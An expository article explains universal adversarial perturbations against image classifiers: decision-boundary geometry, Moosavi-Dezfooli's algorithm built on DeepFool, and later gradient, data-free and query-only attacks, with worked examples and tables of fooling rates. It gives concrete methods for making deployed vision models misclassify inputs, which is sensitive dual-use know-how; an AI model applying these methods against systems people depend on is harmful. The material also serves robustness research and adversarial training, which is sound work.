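# Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Moosavi-Dezfooli's Algorithm and the Geometry of Decision Boundaries

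## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that alters an image classifier's output on most images it is added to. The pattern does not depend on the image, so someone can compute it once, add it to a photograph of a dog, a teapot or a street, and expect the label to change, usually with no visible change to the picture.

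*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and two colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne and ENS de Lyon, introduced an algorithm for finding such patterns. It was presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2017. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), by the same four researchers and Stefano Soatto of UCLA, added two theorems on why the patterns exist. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018. Both theorems concern the shape of the surfaces that separate one label from another, so the subject's vocabulary is mostly geometric.

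### Images as points in space

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories), has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of the image as a point in a space with d = 150,528 dimensions. A perturbation is a vector in the same space, and adding it to the image moves the point.

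A classifier computes a score for each class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and returns the label k(x) of the class with the highest score. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the classifier as partitioning the whole space into regions with different labels. The decision boundary is the set of points z where two regions meet because two classes tie for the highest score, so that fᵢ(z) = fⱼ(z). It is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is a hyperplane. For a deep network, it has no known closed form, so researchers study it by probing near particular images.

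Two norms are commonly used to measure a vector's size. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is its largest absolute entry, which for a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the average ImageNet validation image has an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000 and an ℓ∞ norm of about 250. The 2016 paper limited its universal perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 or an ℓ∞ norm of 10. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changes each by about 5. The ℓ∞ limit allows a larger perturbation, since changing every value by 10 gives an ℓ2 norm of nearly 3,900.

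### The minimal perturbation

The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector, in the ℓ2 norm, that takes the image x to the decision boundary:

r(x) = argmin ‖r‖₂ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

By convention, a point exactly on the boundary counts as having changed label. The length of r(x) is the distance from x to the boundary, and r(x) meets the boundary at a right angle.

The shortest perturbation r(x) that moves x to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. If a ball centred at x grows until it first touches the boundary, r(x) is the radius to the point of contact. The boundary cannot cut into the ball there, so the two share a tangent plane, and a ball's radius is perpendicular to the tangent plane where it ends. Calculus gives the same result. The shortest r for which fᵢ(x + r) − fⱼ(x + r) = 0 must be parallel to the gradient of fᵢ − fⱼ at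 x + r, and a gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which its function is constant. Both arguments assume that the boundary is smooth at the point of contact.

Because r(x) is normal to the boundary, it gives both the distance to the boundary and the boundary's orientation at the nearest point. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, stress that r(x) is normal to the boundary only for the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the ball is a cube, which tends to touch a slanted boundary at a corner, and the line from the centre to that corner need not be perpendicular to the boundary.

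For a two-class linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·x + b, the minimal perturbation has an exact formula:

r(x) = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖₂²

Every r(x) is then parallel to the same vector w. For deep networks, only approximate methods of computing r(x) exist, such as DeepFool, which the 2016 algorithm relies on.

### Image-specific, random and universal perturbations

An image-specific perturbation is computed for a particular image, and r(x) is the smallest possible case. Many attacks instead limit the perturbation's size and look for the vector within that limit that most increases the network's error on the image. A random perturbation depends on neither the image nor the classifier. A universal perturbation falls between image-specific and random ones because it is computed from the classifier and a sample of images, then applied unchanged to images outside that sample.

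Formally, a vector v is a universal perturbation if it satisfies two constraints:

1. ‖v‖ ≤ ξ
2. P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the maximum norm of the perturbation, in the chosen norm, and P is the probability over images x drawn from the distribution of natural images. The number δ is the maximum share of images whose label may stay the same. The probability on the left of the second constraint is the fooling rate. Without the first constraint, the definition would be almost trivial to satisfy, because a perturbation as large as the images could obscure them.

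The required fooling rate, 1 − δ, is a matter of choice. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, observe that there is no natural cutoff between universal and non-universal perturbations, and they treat universality only as the added requirement that the same vector be used for every input. The fooling rate also doesn't depend on the correct label. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog and the perturbation changes its prediction to "cat", the fooling rate rises even though the prediction is now correct. For this reason, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, prefer to report accuracy on perturbed images, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

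### Universal directions

One of the two theorems, the one for flat boundaries, is about a weaker object. A universal direction is a vector v such that, for most images, either adding v or subtracting v changes the label:

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) or k(x − v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses a two-class linear classifier to motivate the distinction between a universal perturbation and a universal direction. Suppose half the images lie on the positive side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 and half on the negative side, all within distance D of it. Let v be a vector parallel to w, pointing towards the negative side and slightly longer than D. Adding v carries every positive image across the boundary and pushes every negative image further from it, so the fooling rate is 50%. Subtracting v does the reverse. For every image, one of these two changes the predicted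 class, so v works on all the images as a universal direction but on only half of them as a perturbation.

Adding a fixed vector v changes w·x + b by the same amount, w·v, for every image, so it can move points across the boundary in only one direction. A universal perturbation of a balanced two-class linear classifier therefore cannot fool more than half the images, whatever its length or direction. In general, if v is a universal direction for a share 1 − δ of images, meaning that either v or −v fools each of them, then at least one of the two must fool at least half that share by itself, but nothing guarantees more. The theorem for curved boundaries gives a true universal perturbation, a single vector with the same sign for every image.

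### Why random noise must be so much longer

Suppose the boundary near x is flat and lies at distance ‖r(x)‖₂, and let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. Walking a distance t along some other unit vector u brings the point closer to the boundary by only t(u·n). To reach it, one has to walk

t = ‖r(x)‖₂ / (u·n)

If u is a random unit vector, its d squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The squared component along n also averages 1/d, so the size of u·n is typically about 1/√d. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the minimal perturbation to reach the boundary. For ImageNet, √d is about 400.

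Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general version. In a random m-dimensional subspace, the shortest vector that changes the label is about √(d/m) times as long as r(x). This factor is √d for a random line, searched in both directions, and 1 for the whole space. At m = d/100 it is only 10. The result extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small, and the limit on curvature becomes stricter as m shrinks.

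They then compared the formula with four trained networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. For subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions, the measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The agreement is close, but the tests stopped well short of m = 1, the case of pure random noise. The theorem's constants are also loosest there, so the √d rule is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

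The approximate ℓ2 lengths for ImageNet, mostly from the 2016 universal perturbations paper, are:

| Vector | ℓ2 norm |
| --- | --- |
| An average image | 50,000 |
| Random noise that changes the label of most images | 20,000 |
| A universal perturbation | 2,000 |
| The minimal perturbation r(x) | 50 |

The last figure is the second divided by √d. The 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues describes the minimal perturbations for two of the networks as 100 times smaller than a typical image, which implies a figure nearer 500. With either figure, the universal perturbation is several times longer than r(x) and a tenth as long as the noise.

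Small universal perturbations are surprising when compared with random noise. If the boundary faced in unrelated directions near different images, any fixed vector v would act like a random vector on each new image, with a component of about ‖v‖₂/√d along that image's normal vector. Even the best universal perturbation would then have to be about as long as random noise to fool the classifier as often. But on CaffeNet, one of the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, a random vector of length 2,000 fools the network on only 10% of validation images, while their universal perturbation of the same length fools it on about 85%. They concluded that the boundaries near different images must be geometrically related.

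Fooling a short list of known images with one perturbation would be much less remarkable. If 100 images have flat boundaries that are equally distant and face in mutually perpendicular directions, the sum of their minimal perturbations reaches all 100 boundaries and is only ten times as long as each perturbation. But it doesn't move another image any closer to its boundary if that boundary faces in a direction perpendicular to all the others. The second constraint in the definition rules out this method because it applies to newly drawn images.

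### Robustness to one kind of attack and the other

At any given budget, a universal perturbation can never do better than the best image-specific attack. Suppose v has norm at most ξ and changes the label of x. Then v is itself a perturbation of x within the budget, and an attacker free to choose a different vector for each image could have chosen v. The images that v fools are thus a subset of those that some perturbation within the budget fools. In the ℓ2 norm this reads:

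fooling rate of v ≤ P( ‖r(x)‖₂ ≤ ξ )

In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) proved two bounds on a network's expected loss, the average penalty for wrong or unconfident answers. The loss on clean images is at most the loss under the worst universal perturbation, which is at most the loss when each image gets its own worst perturbation. A classifier that withstands every image-specific perturbation of size ξ therefore withstands every universal one of that size.

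The guarantee covers the best possible attack, so testing with a weak attack can make it look false. Shafahi and colleagues tested a network trained to resist FGSM, a one-step image-specific attack, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The network classified 95.2% of images correctly under FGSM but only 51.0% under a universal perturbation, which seems to contradict the guarantee. But PGD, an image-specific attack that takes many small steps instead of one large one, cut its accuracy to 0.0%, showing that the network had never been robust to image-specific perturbations.

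The size of the perturbation budget also limits how useful the guarantee is. On ImageNet, universal attacks commonly use an ℓ∞ budget of 10, whereas an image-specific attack often needs only 2 to do considerable damage to an ordinary network. According to Shafahi and colleagues, no ImageNet model at the time could resist image-specific attacks at the larger budget, so nobody could obtain universal robustness at that budget by making a model robust to image-specific attacks.

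Robustness to universal perturbations does not imply robustness to image-specific ones. A CIFAR-10 network that the same researchers trained against universal perturbations kept 91.8% accuracy under a universal attack but only 17.2% under PGD, an image-specific attack. Mummadi and colleagues compared two networks that label every pixel of a street scene, one trained against image-specific perturbations and the other against perturbations shared by small groups of images. They searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would force 95% of the pixels to match a chosen false scene. For the first network, the smallest perturbations they found were 11 for the image-specific attack and 62.5 for the universal one. For the second, they were 5.9 and 111.7, so the second network was harder to fool with a universal perturbation but easier to fool with an image-specific one.

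Their proposed explanation is that an image-specific perturbation can both add structure that belongs to the false scene and erase structure in the real one, for instance by weakening the edges of a windowsill. Erasing requires knowing where the windowsill is, and a universal perturbation has to work on images its maker has never seen, so it can only add structure. Training a network against universal perturbations therefore gives it little protection against erasure.

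## The algorithm for finding a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build a universal perturbation by adding up minimal perturbations, one image at a time. Their algorithm takes a classifier k, a set X of sample images x₁, …, xₘ, a norm budget ξ and a target fooling rate 1 − δ. In their main ImageNet experiments, X held 10,000 training images, about ten per class. The steps are:

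1. Start with v = 0.
2. Go to the next image xᵢ in X. If k(xᵢ + v) ≠ k(xᵢ), then v already fools this image, so skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the shortest extra step that takes xᵢ + v over the decision boundary: Δvᵢ = argmin ‖r‖₂ subject to k(xᵢ + v + r) ≠ k(xᵢ).
4. Add the step and project the sum back into the budget: v ← P(v + Δvᵢ).
5. At the end of X, work out the share of its images that v fools. If the share is at least 1 − δ, stop. If not, make another pass from step 2.

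Step 3 starts from xᵢ + v rather than from xᵢ, so it only has to cover the distance to the boundary that remains after adding v. If v moves the image four-fifths of the way to a flat boundary, the new step covers only the last fifth.

The projection P(u) is the point within the budget that lies closest to u in ordinary distance. For an ℓ2 budget, that means rescaling the whole vector if it is too long:

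P(u) = u · min(1, ξ / ‖u‖₂)

For an ℓ∞ budget, it means clipping each pixel value uⱼ separately:

P(u)ⱼ = max(−ξ, min(ξ, uⱼ))

Rescaling shrinks u without changing its direction, but clipping can change the direction because it alters only the pixel values that exceed the limit. Step 3 minimises the ℓ2 length whichever norm the budget uses, so with an ℓ∞ budget it doesn't find the step with the smallest ℓ∞ norm.

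The stopping rule in step 5 depends on the fooling rate on X, the same images used to compute v. The algorithm never tests v on new images, so generalisation has to be measured afterwards. On ImageNet, the fooling rates on X and on new images differed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

### DeepFool, the solver for each step

The previous section gives the exact solution to step 3 for a linear classifier. For a deep network, the algorithm approximates the solution using *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), which treats the network as linear, takes the exact step for that linear classifier, and repeats from the new point.

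With two classes separated by the sign of a function f, DeepFool starts at z = xᵢ + v and repeats the update

z ← z − f(z) ∇f(z) / ‖∇f(z)‖₂²

until the sign of f changes. Each update replaces f with its tangent approximation at z and jumps to the nearest point where that approximation equals zero. This is Newton's method for finding a root, applied to one equation in many unknowns.

With many classes, let a be the original label. For every other class j, DeepFool computes the score gap f_a(z) − f_j(z) and the gradient difference w_j = ∇f_j(z) − ∇f_a(z). If the scores were linear, the boundary with class j would lie at distance

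(f_a(z) − f_j(z)) / ‖w_j‖₂

DeepFool picks the class for which this distance is smallest and steps straight to that boundary:

z ← z + (f_a(z) − f_j(z)) w_j / ‖w_j‖₂²

It then recomputes all the gaps and gradients, and the nearest class may change. The updates often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so the researchers multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just across.

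DeepFool is greedy and does not always find the shortest perturbation. For example, if f(z) = 4 − ‖z‖₂² in the plane, the boundary is a circle of radius 2, and the boundary point nearest to the starting point (1, 0) is (2, 0), at distance 1. But at (1, 0), f equals 3 and its gradient is (−2, 0), so the first update moves z by 1.5, to (2.5, 0). This changes the label, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation 50% longer than the shortest one.

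On real networks, DeepFool approximated the minimal perturbation much better than FGSM, the one-step attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.27% of the image's ℓ2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet, against 3.5% and 4.7% for FGSM. For an image with a norm of 50,000, the DeepFool figures come to about 135 and 95. This comparison shows which attack finds shorter perturbations, but not how close either comes to the true minimum. In *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023), Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli still wrote that existing methods for measuring minimal ℓ2 perturbations either required a lot of computation or were not very accurate, and they proposed a new family of attacks to improve on them.

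An inexact step does limited harm to the universal algorithm, which needs only a short step that moves the image across the decision boundary. A step that is too long uses up more of the allowed norm than necessary. Running time is a bigger problem. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on a modest graphics card of the time, so a pass over 10,000 images would take more than two hours if v did not already fool any of them.

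### A worked example with three images

Three images with flat boundaries in two dimensions are enough to show both how the algorithm succeeds and how it can get stuck. A perturbation v fools an image once n·v reaches c, where n is the unit vector pointing straight at the boundary and c is the distance to it:

| Image | n | c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1)/√2 | 1.1 |

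With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, one pass produces a vector that fools the classifier on all three images. Image 1 needs the step (1, 0), so v = (1, 0). Image 2 then needs (0, 1), so v = (1, 1). The length of v is now √2 ≈ 1.41, which is within the budget, so projection leaves it unchanged. For image 3, n·v = 1.41 already exceeds 1.1, so the algorithm skips it and v remains (1, 1).

Now lower the budget to 1.2. After the step for image 2, v = (1, 1) is too long, and projection rescales it to (0.85, 0.85). This still fools image 3, since n·v = 1.2, but it has lost image 1 and never quite reaches the boundary of image 2. The next passes go as follows, with image 3 skipped each time:

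| Pass | Image | v after projection | Images fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | (0.85, 0.85) | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | (0.91, 0.78) | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.81, 0.89) | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | (0.90, 0.80) | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | (0.80, 0.89) | 3 |

From there v alternates between about (0.89, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.89) indefinitely. It never fools more than one image at the end of a pass, although (1, 0.66), whose length of 1.198 is within the budget, would fool images 1 and 3. If the target fooling rate is two-thirds, the algorithm runs forever without finding this solution.

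Projection undoes earlier progress. Each step moves one image exactly to its boundary, so any later shrinking pulls it back. The algorithm also has no way to drop an image. Fooling both image 1 and image 2 takes a vector of length √2, which exceeds this budget, so it would be better to abandon one of them. Instead, the algorithm returns to both on every pass, and the step for each image undoes the step for the other.

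In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) attribute the same behaviour in practice to different images pushing v in conflicting directions, which makes the updates oscillate and often leaves the search with a poor result. Shafahi and colleagues also point out that the outer loop has no guarantee of converging. The usual remedy is to cap the number of passes.

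### Why the result is neither the smallest nor unique

The algorithm accepts any v that satisfies the two constraints and does not try to shorten it. In the example with a budget of 1.5, suppose the target fooling rate were only one-third. The vector (1, 0), of length 1, meets that target after the first image. But the algorithm checks the fooling rate only between passes, so it returns (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

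The order of the images matters too. Suppose the budget stays at 1.5 but the algorithm visits the images in the order 1, 3, 2. Image 1 gives v = (1, 0). This doesn't fool image 3, because image 2 hasn't contributed to v yet, so image 3's step moves v to (1.28, 0.28). Image 2's step then moves v to (1.28, 1), which has length 1.62, and projection brings it back to (1.18, 0.92). This fools images 1 and 3 but not image 2. Later passes bring v closer to (1.12, 1.00), but it never gets there. In the original order, the algorithm needed only one pass.

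On a deep network, order has a much larger effect, because there are thousands of steps and many directions to choose from. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled X in five ways and computed a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet from each. The five patterns looked similar, but the cosine of the angle between any two was at most 0.1, so they were at least 84° apart. The researchers used this to generate many different universal perturbations for one network.

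*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes an improvement by Dai and Shu that keeps the loop but changes how each step is chosen. They take a step that points in a similar direction to the previous one, rather than the shortest step over the boundary. This raised the fooling rate by 9% and sped up convergence. The shortest step for one image is evidently not the best for the whole set, because a slightly longer step in a similar direction to the others loses less in the projection.

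### Gradient steps on the average loss

The attack that largely replaced the original algorithm drops the minimal perturbations altogether. Shafahi and colleagues choose v to maximise the network's average loss over the sample:

L(v) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ + v), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss used in training, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. To climb this function, the attack takes a small batch B of images, averages the gradient of the loss over the batch, moves v a short way and projects:

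g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ℓ(xᵢ + v), summed over the images in B

v ← P(v + α sign(g))

The sign function replaces each entry of g by +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same amount α. According to the gradient, this step raises the loss faster than any other that changes no pixel value by more than α. Taking the sign also keeps the step from becoming tiny when the gradients in a batch partly cancel. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8, sign steps cut a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.8%, while plain gradient steps of the same nominal size cut it to 42.6%. Building up the step with momentum or the Adam optimiser worked about as well as taking the sign.

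A batch fits onto a graphics card in one go, and each update needs one gradient calculation instead of a full run of DeepFool per image. Shafahi and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 5,000 ImageNet images for ten passes with an ℓ∞ budget of 10:

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Accuracy under the original algorithm | 40.7% | 36.0% |
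| Accuracy under the gradient attack | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, original algorithm | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient attack | 482 s | 953 s |

The gradient attack was stronger than the original algorithm and 6 to 20 times faster. Its speed also made it practical to recompute a universal perturbation throughout a network's training. Limiting the original to ten passes may be somewhat unfair, since it is meant to run until it reaches a fooling rate. But it isn't guaranteed to reach that rate, so some limit is unavoidable.

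### Why the loss must be clipped

The cross-entropy loss on an image grows without bound as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, so a single image can dominate the average.

Suppose there are 100 images, all with a loss near zero. One perturbation raises the loss on a single image to 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, for an average of about 10. Another raises the loss on every image to 5, so the network gives each correct label a probability of less than 1%. An attack that maximizes average loss would select the first perturbation, which fools the network on one image, over the second, which probably fools it on all 100.

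Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a constant β:

ℓ̂(xᵢ + v) = min( ℓ(xᵢ + v), β )

They use β = 9, which changes the averages in the example to 0.09 and 5, so the second perturbation scores higher. Once an image's loss passes the cap, its gradient is zero and the image stops influencing v, much as the original algorithm skips an image that v already fools.

A cap of 9 is also safe for ImageNet, because it removes only images that are already misclassified. A loss of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.00012 for the correct label. With 1,000 classes, the most probable class must have a probability of at least 0.001, so the correct label cannot be the top prediction. In tests on Inception-V3, using five random subsets of the training images, the attack was more effective with β = 9 than with no cap.

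Even with clipping, a higher average loss does not always mean a higher fooling rate. In the three-image example with a budget of 1.2, let each image's loss be the distance v has moved it towards its boundary, capped at the boundary itself. The total loss is 0.85 + 0.85 + 1.1 = 2.80 for (0.85, 0.85) and 1 + 0.66 + 1.1 = 2.76 for (1, 0.66). Gradient steps would therefore settle on (0.85, 0.85), which fools one image, rather than (1, 0.66), which fools two. The researchers cite convergence guarantees as an advantage of stochastic gradient methods, but those guarantees assume a step size that shrinks over time, whereas their ImageNet runs used signed gradients and a fixed step of 1.

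### When the signs cancel

Taking the sign of each batch's gradient discards its magnitude, so an update from a small gradient can cancel one from a large gradient. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, illustrate this with two successive batches. For one pixel value, the first gradient is −0.01 and the second is 1.00. Their sum favours an increase, but their signs are −1 and +1, so the two updates cancel. Small batches make this more common because their gradients vary more and they require more updates.

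Larger batches give steadier gradients, but Liu and colleagues found that very large ones made the perturbation work less well on new images. They suspect that the search settles on sharp peaks of the loss, where a slightly different image or model changes the loss a lot. Their method, SGA, takes a series of trial steps with small batches, adds up the raw gradients, and applies the sign once to the total. The small batches keep the search noisy, and summing before taking the sign prevents small gradients from cancelling large ones of the opposite sign.

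### What methods of 2025 and 2026 change

The batch gradient loop is now the common starting point, and much recent work keeps its basic form. *CIVA* (2026), a paper on attacking agents that act on video, uses it as a standard baseline called UAP-RL. This baseline takes signed gradient steps on batches of recorded frames, with a loss that measures how far the agent's choice of action shifts. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) applies the loop to decoders for radio signals, but averages the gradient over the whole sample and does not take its sign.

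*Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, still uses the original loop's structure. It visits one sample at a time, skips those that v already fools and projects after each step. It replaces DeepFool with a single gradient step as long as the maximum allowed for v, changes only the features an attacker can modify, and stops after a fixed number of passes. This long step saves time but makes it easier to undo earlier progress. If v is already at its maximum length and the new step is perpendicular to it, one visit turns v by 45°.

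Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, train v on images and a network that they have deliberately made harder to fool. For each batch, their method, DM-UAP, first adjusts a copy of the network's weights for ten steps so that it classifies the batch more confidently. It then adjusts the images for ten steps for the same purpose. Finally, it updates v to raise the loss on the adjusted images and network. The allowed adjustments start small and grow over 20 passes. The idea is that a perturbation that succeeds against many nearby versions of the network relies less on quirks of one set of weights or one sample of images.

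They compared it with the earlier methods, including AT-UAP (2022), which adjusts the images but not the weights. For VGG-16, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the fooling rates on ImageNet's validation images were:

| Method | 10,000 sample images | 500 sample images | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original algorithm | 75.4% | 26.7% | – |
| Batch gradient steps | 92.8% | 73.1% | 28 min |
| AT-UAP | 96.7% | 90.1% | 73 min |
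| SGA | 97.8% | 92.6% | 89 min |
| DM-UAP | 98.4% | 96.8% | 141 min |

With 10,000 images, DM-UAP improves little on SGA and takes about 1.6 times as long. With 500 images, the choice of method matters a great deal. On ResNet-152, a deeper network, plain gradient steps fooled 18.9% of images in this setting, barely more than the original algorithm's 18.0%, while DM-UAP fooled 83.9%.

The comparison probably understates how well the original algorithm works. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on ResNet-152 with 10,000 images, the resulting perturbation fooled the network on 57.4% of the validation set, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported 84.0% with a sample of the same size. Part of that gap could be due to the runs stopping at different points.

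Nishad and colleagues also look for the smallest perturbation. They work mainly with data such as loan applications and network traffic, where the features must also obey rules, such as a limit on the ratio of debt to income. They minimise ‖v‖₂² subject to the condition that v fools every sample and breaks no rule. They give each condition a weight, called a multiplier, that grows as long as v violates the condition, and they add a penalty on the square of the violation. Each update of v takes all the samples into account at once, so the step for one sample cannot simply overwrite the step for the previous one. For the three images above, without any extra rules, the exact solution is (1, 1).

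Their method's success rate was 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points higher than the strongest competitor's, depending on the dataset, and it ran at least 45 times faster than the most efficient competitor. The setting is easier than ImageNet in one respect, because they compute a separate perturbation for each class's samples. As the two-class linear example showed, a vector that only has to move points across a boundary in one direction avoids the hardest conflict.

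In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) look for one perturbation that works on many networks. They target CLIP models, which convert images and captions into vectors in a shared space and have no fixed list of labels. The attack therefore lowers the similarity between the vectors for the clean and perturbed images. It uses signed gradient steps with an ℓ∞ limit of 12 and draws on a pool of up to 64 models.

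Computing gradients for all 64 models at every step would be slow, so the attack picks up to 16 each time. It scores each model by how well that model has been resisting v, plus a bonus for models it has rarely tried, and picks those with the highest scores. This resembles the original algorithm's rule of working only on images that v doesn't yet fool, with models in place of images. The results improve mostly with the size of the pool, and the researchers acknowledge from their own tests that the exact scoring rule is not the main reason for the method's success.

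A universal perturbation can even be found without sample images. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, noticed that a network classifies different parts of a universal perturbation as different objects. It labelled one whole pattern "safe", but crops of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Lee, Song and Son add random noise to the current v, cut out crops, enlarge them to full size and use them as training images. The attack then increases the activations inside the network's layers, giving more weight to the crops that v has affected least. Across five ImageNet networks, the resulting perturbations fooled 90.0% of images on average, compared with 95.9% for DM-UAP, which used 10,000 real images.

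### Searching without gradients

All of these attacks need the network's gradients, which requires access to its weights. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs has to estimate the gradient or do without it. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) estimates it by nudging v slightly in chosen directions and measuring how the network's confidence in the correct label changes. It uses confidence because the label stays the same under almost every small nudge, and so doesn't show which direction to move v. The paper tests the method on one class of small greyscale images at a time, a much smaller problem than ImageNet.

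Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, use an evolutionary algorithm instead. It keeps a population of 50 candidate perturbations and scores each one by

fitness = misclassification rate − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ξ)

where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the budget. To produce the next generation, the algorithm repeatedly draws a few candidates at random and keeps the fittest as a parent. It mixes the pixel values of two parents, and replaces 0.5% of the values in some of the offspring with random ones. It also sets some pixel values to zero until the candidates come within the budget. The budget itself tightens from 85 to 35 over 64 generations, measured on the rescaled pixel values that the networks take as input.

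Two details of the design came from failed attempts. The researchers first followed the standard practice of carrying the best candidate over unchanged into each new generation. A large perturbation from the first generation then remained the best candidate for the whole run, because its offspring lost more from being less effective than they gained from being smaller. Dropping this practice fixed the problem. The researchers also found that scoring candidates on a new batch of 64 images in every generation made the scores too erratic, while keeping one batch would have tailored v to those images, so they changed the batch every four generations.

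The final perturbation, computed on GoogLeNet alone, lowered that network's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. It also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 30.9% and that of ViT-B/16, which has a different type of architecture, from 81.1% to 58.2%. An earlier evolutionary attack needed 1,408 generations to lower GoogLeNet's accuracy to 44.6%, with a mean squared pixel change of 394. The new perturbation kept that change below 50, which corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of at most about 2,740 on the 0-to-255 scale.

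This is a large improvement on earlier evolutionary searches, but gradients remain much more effective when they are available. The gradient attack of Shafahi and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) to 19.8%, although its budget allows a somewhat larger ℓ2 norm. Evolution mainly made the perturbation smaller. In one run that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% in the first generation to 54.7% in the last, while the noise faded visibly.

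## How often universal perturbations fool networks

In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm on six ImageNet networks. All six were convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small learned filters. For each network, the researchers computed a perturbation from 10,000 training images and then added it to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, none of which the algorithm had used. They did this once with an ℓ2 budget of 2,000 and once with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. In either norm, that is about 4% of the size of an average image. The fooling rates were:

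| Network | ℓ2, sample images | ℓ2, new images | ℓ∞, sample images | ℓ∞, new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

Under the ℓ∞ budget, fooling rates on new images ranged from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The perturbations worked almost as well on new images as on the sample used to compute them, and in three of the twelve comparisons they worked slightly better.

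These rates show that effective perturbations exist, but they don't rank the networks by robustness. The algorithm stops once it reaches its target fooling rate, and a better search may find a perturbation within the same size limit that fools the network more often. With the same ℓ∞ limit and number of sample images, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 method, DM-UAP, fooled VGG-19 on 97.8% of validation images, GoogLeNet on 93.3% and ResNet-152 on 92.9%. VGG-19 had the lowest ℓ∞ rate in 2016, but DM-UAP fooled it more often than the other two.

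### What a fooling rate hides

The fooling rate is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes, and such a change doesn't always reduce accuracy. For example, a network might have 70% clean accuracy and a perturbation might have a 78% fooling rate. If the perturbation changes correct and incorrect labels at the same rate and never corrects a mistake, the network still classifies 0.70 × 0.22 ≈ 15% of images correctly. If it changes every incorrect label, again without correcting any, those images account for 30 of the 78 points, so accuracy falls by only 48 points, to 22%. Accuracy can be higher than 22% only if the perturbation corrects some mistakes.

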